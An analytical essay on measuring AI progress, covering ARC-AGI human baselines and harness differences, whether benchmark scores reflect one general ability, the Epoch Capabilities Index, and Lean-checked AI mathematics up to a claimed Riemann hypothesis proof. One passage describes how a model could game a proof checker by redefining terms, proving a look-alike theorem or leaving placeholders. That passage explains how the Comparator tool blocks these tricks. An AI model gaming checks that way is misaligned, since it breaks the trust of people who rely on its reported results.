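ARC Prize reports that people solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the public games. All ten testers finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Overall, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the same logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent under the official rule. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one fits the completion counts, and Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 is clearly wrong. The average is probably lower on the secret games, which are harder.

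momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between 100 per cent for people and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result. That is too harsh, since ARC Prize published the rule and the human data. But the contrast does set the combined achievements of a group against one system's score. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who gave up before finishing it. Matching it is a higher standard than matching a typical person, particularly on late levels that few people reach.

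ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the listed human score of 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 was one person's actual score. It argues, based on ARC Prize's technical report, that the 100 per cent listed for ARC-AGI-2 should be about 53 per cent.

### How fast the scores rose

AI systems took about five years to score highly on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20 per cent of the secret tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5 per cent. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with about 170 times as much computing.

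ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for AI models for little more than a year. The best models scored about 3 per cent in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a task, while the best competition entry, built on a much smaller model, scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a task. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

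ARC-AGI-3 rose faster still. These are official scores on the 55 secret games, all from ARC Prize's minimal test software:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| By July | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

With different software, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same games.

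### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for both harnesses at each setting of the model's reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
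| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. Suppose Astra presses a key and its shape doesn't move. In its private reasoning, it concludes that there is a wall and compares two ways round. It then replies with its next move and a short note about the wall. With the Standard harness, Astra has the note on its next turn but not the reasoning, so it must compare the routes again unless it wrote down the comparison. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's system also restores the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the system replaces the older parts with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

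ARC Prize treats the Standard results as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on Standard, compared with 30.2 for Opus 5 and 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done this.

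OpenAI had argued for the other approach five weeks before Astra's release. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness of the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That is room for about 40 pictures of the game, at 4,096 cells each, and some games take hundreds of moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and runs them with the same settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

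Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost.

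Oddly, Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little, which supports OpenAI's explanation. A model that can't reason privately may reason in its visible reply instead, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, giving every model the same interface handicaps some more than others, because some companies train their models to do more of their reasoning in private.

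Despite this flaw, the Standard score is better for ranking models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score is fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. TNW's headline overstates how much the harness helped. The adapter contains no advice about the games, and Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with similar settings on easier games.

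According to TNW, OpenAI's draft announcement gave a score of 98.6 per cent, and the published version gave 99.99 per cent. The first figure matches the run at maximum effort, and the second is close to the best of the six runs. Reporting only the best run is selective, but here it raised the score by only about 1.4 points.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted plus $5 for each one they finished, or roughly $35 per finished game if they finish 42 per cent. The run was therefore about ten times as expensive as the testers, though prices for running a given model have tended to fall.

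### Learning or preparation

The rise from under 1 per cent to 99.9 in less than six months exaggerates how much the models improved. Part of the rise came from letting them keep their reasoning, and part came from the squared scoring rule. A system that cuts its actions from four times the human number to exactly the human number becomes four times as efficient, but its score rises from 6 per cent to 100.

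Even on the Standard harness, the best score doubled between July and September. The models may have become better at learning unfamiliar tasks, or developers may have trained them specifically for the games once they knew what the games looked like.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the older puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, during a test on ARC-AGI-2, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material. This doesn't show that it had seen the secret tasks, and a model can do well without seeing them. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check its answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and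 repeat the cycle for millions of puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes this method and concludes that future secret tests must differ more from the public examples.

The 110 secret games follow that advice, but a developer can still practise on other games with the same screen and controls. The best outside check for this is a test of Opus 5 on Witness, the researcher Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and ARC Prize attributed its 30.2 per cent score to better reasoning. The Decoder reports that it scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as a rival model, Kimi K3, and Anthropic's Fable 5. It improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than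 its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on. Witness is one small private benchmark, but it is useful here because its games vary in how familiar they are.

Astra was not tested this way at its release, but ARC Prize's account of how it played makes memorised recipes an unlikely explanation. Astra kept its own compact shorthand for the objects, rules and plans in each game. When ARC Prize ran it in another harness that let it write programs, it began the game tu93 with a maze solver, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. A system that does this in dozens of games it has never seen is learning something about each one.

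Astra could still have acquired the general method through practice on thousands of similar games. The two explanations are compatible. Most likely, Astra learns new games of this family very quickly, and training for the family helped. ARC-AGI-3 can't show how well it would learn something quite different.

In July, Sol scored above 90 per cent on both sets of grid puzzles but 7.8 on the games. Most of this apparent failure to carry skill over from the puzzles to the games was due to the harness and to comparing Sol with a baseline that most people don't reach. With its memory restored, Sol scored 38.3 on the public games, not far below OpenAI's estimate of 48 for the average tester.

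Specially built harnesses have raised scores even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what they had observed. The team reports 99 per cent on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. ARC Prize hasn't verified this result, and the team used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better score. Such gains may not carry over to other games. A harness from Duke University, tuned on three of the games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one other game but left it at 0 on another.

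ARC Prize took the success on the first game as proof that models could read the screen well enough and that their difficulty was reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that scores depend more on perception than on planning. People see a picture, while models on the official test get rows of numbers. If perception is a large part of the problem, some of the rise in scores since March comes from models getting better at reading number grids, which has little to do with learning new skills.

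### ARC Prize's position on AGI

In April 2026, when the best score was about half a per cent, ARC Prize published its human data and presented it as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI". It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. In September its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". On the same day, ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, and Knoop said that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

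ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this is less of a retreat than it looks. It rightly reasoned that the definition covers any skill, while the games have fixed rules, clear goals and a small screen, unlike most of what people learn to do. A system could master all of them and still be slow to learn a trade.

The rise still counts for something despite this caution. Chollet and his colleagues wrote at the launch that the official leaderboard was meant to give the public a sense of how close models were to human-level general intelligence. A large gain on it should therefore count as progress, as long as it doesn't come from preparation for the test, and ARC Prize described Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization". Failure on such a test can be evidence against AGI, even though success doesn't establish it. But the failures of early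 2026 were weaker evidence than ARC Prize supposed, because its harness held some models back and most of its own testers would have scored well below 100 per cent.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Few people could pass a test of either. Failing one would show that a system falls short of the best researchers, but the system might still learn as efficiently as an ordinary person, which is the standard in ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

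## Whether scores on different tests reflect one general ability

A high score on one family of games would be stronger evidence of AGI if models that did well on it also did well on everything else. For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether people who do well on one kind of test also do well on others.

### The general factor

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Suppose several hundred people take three tests, and their scores correlate as follows (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one; the numbers are invented):

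| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Puzzles | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a way to find hidden quantities that would produce such a table. One is enough here. If it correlates 0.82 with vocabulary, 0.61 with arithmetic and 0.49 with puzzles, multiplying any two of those numbers gives the correlation between the two tests. Psychologists call the hidden quantity the general factor, or g. Squaring each number gives the share of that test's variance that g accounts for, and in this example the shares average 43 per cent.

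Many studies of AI models use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most of their total variance. For the same table, that sum captures 60 per cent of the variance, but it would capture 33 per cent even if the three tests were uncorrelated. Percentages from different methods, or from different numbers of tests, are therefore only roughly comparable.

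*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, the first component typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in test scores. Krakauer distinguishes this well-established pattern from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative explanation in 1916. If every test draws on many small skills, and any two tests share some of them, the scores will correlate even if nobody has a general capacity.

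### Models as test-takers

Krakauer applied the same kind of analysis to AI models instead of people. He looked at 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across those 19, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

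Part of that comes from the calendar. If children aged 6 to 16 all take the same tests, the oldest will do best at everything. Krakauer subtracted the score he would expect from each model's release date, and the share fell to 77 per cent. He also analysed each period separately, using four or five of the benchmarks:

| Period | Share on four benchmarks | Share on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
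| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

His explanation is that until early 2024 every company used the same approach, building larger models and training them on more data, so models differed mainly in how far each company had taken it. Companies then began to specialise in reasoning, programming and tool use. He concludes that AI is moving towards a growing variety of abilities rather than general intelligence in the psychologist's sense.

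The fall to 64 per cent is too weak to support this. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see what chance alone would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, shuffled scores give a first component of 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty. This happens more often with four models. Krakauer himself says four models can't establish a second factor.

The fall from 92 to 77 per cent has better support, but it may have happened because models bunched together near the top of the tests. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between those two periods. When models bunch together, the real differences between their scores shrink and noise makes up more of the remaining variation. That weakens the general factor, as it would in a class of equally able pupils.

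Krakauer then removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which a gain in one ability comes with a loss in another. But once we subtract a model's general level, a model above that level on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests of equal weight and spread, the average remaining correlation is $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$ even without any trade-off. The pairings are more informative: competition mathematics was grouped with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

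Larger samples also have a dominant first factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that it explained about 66 per cent of the variance across 12 tests, and they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds no second factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent for the first factor, but finds up to three factors that exceed chance. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues also found three factors, namely reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results to studies that don't meet the conditions for factor analysis, such as having a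 broad enough set of tests.

The choice of tests probably matters. The share is lower, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a wider range of tasks, including office work, video and games. Epoch had to estimate many missing scores, so the figure is approximate. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at multi-step work with software tools but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The analysis calls this component "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models, while the bottom five all came from OpenAI.

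### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures so much, it is tempting to give each model a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and borrowed from school testing, where pupils who sat different exams have to be compared on one scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

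where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score rises from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21.

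Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or company names. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

According to Epoch AI, the highest value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. From o1-mini that month (136.6) to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5), the rise was closer to 15 points a year. Fifteen points is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A gain of that size would raise a model's score from 50 to 77 per cent on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, and to 96 per cent on one with ARC-AGI's.

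The zero of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, so a 10 per cent rise in scores over a year does not mean that models became 10 per cent more capable. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a value means nothing by itself, so no number on the scale marks AGI. The steps on the scale are equal only if the assumed curve is right, and a steady rise on the index can accompany an accelerating rise in another measure. For example, when Epoch launched the index, a gain of about 5 points accompanied a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

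### What gaming one benchmark could do to the index

Epoch concedes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that the index then overestimates their models. A rough calculation shows by how much. Take a model that scores near 50 per cent on $n$ benchmarks, all with the same slope and the same amount of noise. Near the midpoint, one point of capability adds $\alpha/4$ to the expected score, so inflating a single score by $\Delta$ raises the model's index by about

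$$\frac{4\Delta}{\alpha n}$$

With ten benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI, inflating one score by 20 percentage points adds only 0.4 points to the index. With four benchmarks as shallow as WeirdML, it adds 2.5, or two months of progress at the recent rate. Four is the fewest mid-range scores with which Epoch will rate a model. The 90 per cent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so even the larger effect is within the stated uncertainty. (A gamed score close to 100 per cent would have more effect, because on this curve going from 95 to 99 per cent takes as much capability as going from 50 to 84.)

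One gamed benchmark therefore can't explain the trend. If all models gained equally from gaming it, the fit would give that benchmark a lower difficulty and leave the models' index scores about the same. Gaming every benchmark at once is a more serious possibility, because inflating all of a model's mid-range scores by 20 points would add roughly 4 to 10 points to its index, depending on the slopes. But the inflation would have to grow every year to produce a rise of 15 points every year, and the retests on fresh questions showed the smallest gaps in the strongest models.

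### Why the scores rise together

Scores on different tests may rise together because a model uses one underlying ability for everything. They may also rise together because models differ mainly in how much computing and data went into them. Most models learn from much the same web text, which covers law, chemistry and programming together, so a bigger model knows more about each. This resembles Thomson's theory of many small skills. Or developers may work through the same list of benchmarks and pay separately for progress on each, in which case the scores rise together because developers increase spending on all the benchmarks at once.

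Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. For pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, it is 0.79, and for pairs from different categories 0.68. All three explanations fit these numbers, and the spread of release dates inflates them anyway. Two further observations would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | On an unusual test that no developer prepared for | Among models with the same data and computing |
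|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | Scores follow the models' general rank | Correlations remain |
| Shared data and scale | Scores follow it only if the web covers the subject | Correlations largely disappear |
| Same targets | Scores have little to do with it | Correlations remain, but only on the targeted tests |

In its analysis of Claudiness, Epoch AI proposes the first of these tests but points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training. The private Witness games come close to such a test. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored about the same on them, although the index puts Opus 5 four points ahead. But the two models' intervals on the index overlap, and one pair of models isn't enough to settle the question. A better, more direct experiment would be for a company to train a model further on one subject, such as chemistry, and see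 whether its scores in law and planning also rise. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the best models.

The evidence so far favours a mixture of general ability and more specialised skills. The first factor remains when Krakauer removes the effect of release dates, so the rise in scores over time doesn't fully explain it. Claudiness is slight evidence that models develop the particular skills their companies train them for. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

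It matters for forecasting whether scores are rising mostly because of a shared ability or because of training aimed at particular tasks. If the cause is mostly a shared ability, rising scores are evidence about tasks that nobody has tested. Scores raised by targeted training are evidence mainly about the targeted tasks, and progress on other tasks then depends on somebody paying for it. That could still produce very broad systems, since AI companies have a great deal of money.

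### From sound inferences to a broad claim

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that even good evidence from each test may not justify a claim about general ability. It calls an inference projectible if we have adequate grounds for extending it from observed cases to a stated set of new ones. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used emeralds as an example. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. We can't tell from these observations alone which hypothesis to extend to new emeralds.

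High scores in law, mathematics and programming could mean that a model has general ability, or only that it does well on short, self-contained written tasks with checkable answers. Adding medicine and accounting tests in the same format doesn't show which is right, because the two explanations predict different results only on other kinds of tasks.

Reynolds's main point concerns chains of inferences. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, and $\mathrm{Warr}$ means that the evidence justifies an inference, then

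$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \land \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

An inference from A to B and another from B to C can each be justified even when the inference from A to C is not. In a hypothetical example, one study finds that a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in its memos. These results suggest that the finished memos are safe, but if the software that looks up cases misses a decisive one in a fifth of requests, a fifth of the memos are defective. Both findings are still true, because neither study looked at missing cases.

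A chain can also break when the two studies measure the same thing. Suppose that a weak system makes 40 errors in 100 memos and a strong one makes 10, and that reviewers catch 45 of the 50, or 90 per cent. It would seem that one error gets past them from the strong system and four from the weak one. But suppose the strong system's errors are harder to spot, so that reviewers catch only 7 of its 10 and 38 of the other 40. Then three errors remain from the strong system and two from the weak one. (These numbers are invented to illustrate Reynolds's argument.)

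A critic could answer that we often accept such chains of inference for people. Employers infer from a law degree that someone can probably write a clear letter and learn a new filing system, because long experience shows which abilities go together in people, and g does predict job performance. Reynolds does not rule out similar evidence for AI. He accepts that correlations across subjects are better evidence of generality than a count of subjects, and that someone could extend the chain by testing each link, but he objects to assuming that the links hold.

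### Jagged ability

Test scores that support broad conclusions about people may not support them about AI systems, which can be superhuman at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Researchers call this jagged ability. GPT-5 outscored the top 1 per cent of human contestants on a hard mathematics contest, yet it got no points for storing new memories in the Hendrycks profile. We could safely assume that a student who won that contest could remember a shopping list from the day before. GPT-5's score was good evidence of its mathematical ability, but not of its ability to store new memories.

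A strong general factor can exist even when all models share a weakness, because the factor describes differences between models. If every model scores zero on a memory test, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with anything, so the test drops out of the analysis. The first component could capture 90 per cent of the variance even if all the models had the same serious gap. The Epoch index has a similar limit, since it can keep rising as long as models improve on the other benchmarks.

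Jaggedness is easy to exaggerate because people collect surprising failures and rarely list the simple tasks that a model gets right. Some gaps also come from the harness, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Gaps can close quickly, as the one on ARC-AGI-2 did, but fixing a known weakness doesn't show how many unknown ones remain.

Measuring how common the gaps in models' abilities are would take a sample of tasks chosen without regard to what models do well or badly, for example by drawing at random from records of what adults do in a week. Benchmarks are not chosen this way. Their makers drop tests that have become too easy, and Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best models do poorly attract the most attention. Repeating the measurement each year would also show whether the gaps are closing in tasks that no developer had aimed at.

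## Solving problems whose answers nobody had

When a model solves an open problem, it can't have memorised the solution, because nobody had one. The scoring also doesn't depend on an answer key, which can contain errors, as FrontierMath's did. The most prominent results of this kind come from mathematics, where software can check a proof that no person has read.

### New problems and machine-checked proofs

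A problem can look open only because the people who keep track of it have missed the solution. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on these problems, didn't know about. A few months later, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several other Erdős problems. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

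Even when nobody has solved a problem, a model may only need to combine known ideas to solve it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) follow the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model reproduces a published proof. Towards the other, it recombines published techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it.

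Experts have to check a proof written in ordinary language. Lean is a programming language for proofs, in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A model could still try to game this check by redefining "prime number" so that the theorem becomes trivial, proving a different theorem that looks similar, or leaving a gap with Lean's placeholder `sorry`. A tool called Comparator blocks these tricks. It checks that the theorem's statement and every definition it uses match a trusted copy, rejects extra axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. People still have to make sure that the trusted copy states the intended problem.

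### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes can be from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the estimate's error there to about 1.1 million. Computers have counted the primes that far, but the hypothesis also limits the error for numbers too large for any computer to reach.

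On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with an internal version of Claude over about six weeks. He published a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. He also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that govern primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

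Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement in another branch of mathematics. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as $x^3$ does at 0, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. The new argument imitates multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", a technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be.

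Volunteers checked the code within a day. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof of the original hypothesis. Their statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through four criteria:

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
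2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one. The checks used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

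The first criterion is the only one that relies mainly on people's judgement, and that judgement is unusually safe here because the definition existed before the proof. Maier adds that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, a classical statement equivalent to the hypothesis. They probably couldn't have done that if the definition were wrong. None of this requires trusting Anthropic, which matters because Alpöge announced the proof the day after the company's stock-market debut.

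Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November. Three days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that was about 76,000 lines long. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that all six kernels he ran accepted this proof, and that the theorems, including the generalised ones, follow from only Lean's three standard axioms.

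### What the checks left open

Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from start to finish when he released it. He had mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, but later said the figure was a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he also conceded the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

Explanations have followed quickly but remain incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page working draft derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, but it reduces that bound to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a six-page note that Olga Holtz of Berkeley wrote with ChatGPT's help and published on 2 December. She proves that if a related sum stays below a certain bound, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because any zero off the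 critical line would make the sum swing above the bound. She relies on the Lean proof for the hard part, which is showing that the sum stays below the bound. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that were prepared with much help from AI and that no independent person has fully reviewed.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, general acceptance and at least two years of scrutiny, so the institute probably could not pay before the end of 2028 even if it had no doubts about AI. The delay is therefore not evidence against the proof.

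The most important unknown for judging AI is how much Alpöge contributed. He had been preparing for this problem since his student days, and he says he chose the general approach before Claude "far outpaced" him. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, notes that he has not disclosed his prompts or computing budget, and that Claude was clearly not working alone.

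Anthropic had also asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis in the summer of 2026, and it failed. But Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined its work, which led to a proof that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line. The previous record was just over five twelfths. The comparison with November is rough because Claude had improved by then and Alpöge was guiding it, and we can't tell which change explains the different result.

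The August result also illustrates Tao's scale. Ye (2026) built a new proof of a bound of this kind from older papers in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, and asked whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude. Perhaps someone could have, but picking the right two papers is much easier once the result is known.

### Counting the failures

In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." A company that solves 5 of the 1,000 problems it tries can therefore publish the same proofs as one that solves 5 of 10.

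OpenAI's release of ten mathematical results in August 2026 had this weakness. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them a "selection" and estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many. eWeek asked for a set of open problems chosen in advance, with every failure counted.

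Epoch AI published one a month later, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). From the 652 Erdős problems still open, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must produce a Lean proof or disproof that passes Comparator. It can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but has no internet connection or human help.

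GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 an attempt and a 3 per cent success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving one of these important open problems at roughly $10,000. Counting only the two successes would give about $230 each, because it leaves out the cost of the failed attempts.

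The score alone doesn't prove that Astra is better than Sol. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, a given model would solve both about a quarter of the time. The repeat attempts are more convincing. With larger budgets and varied setups, Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, while each of the other models had failed on both. It also solved three more problems at least once. But Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. Success therefore seems to depend much more on the problem than on luck, and spending $10,000 on one particular problem probably won't solve it. Epoch spent more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

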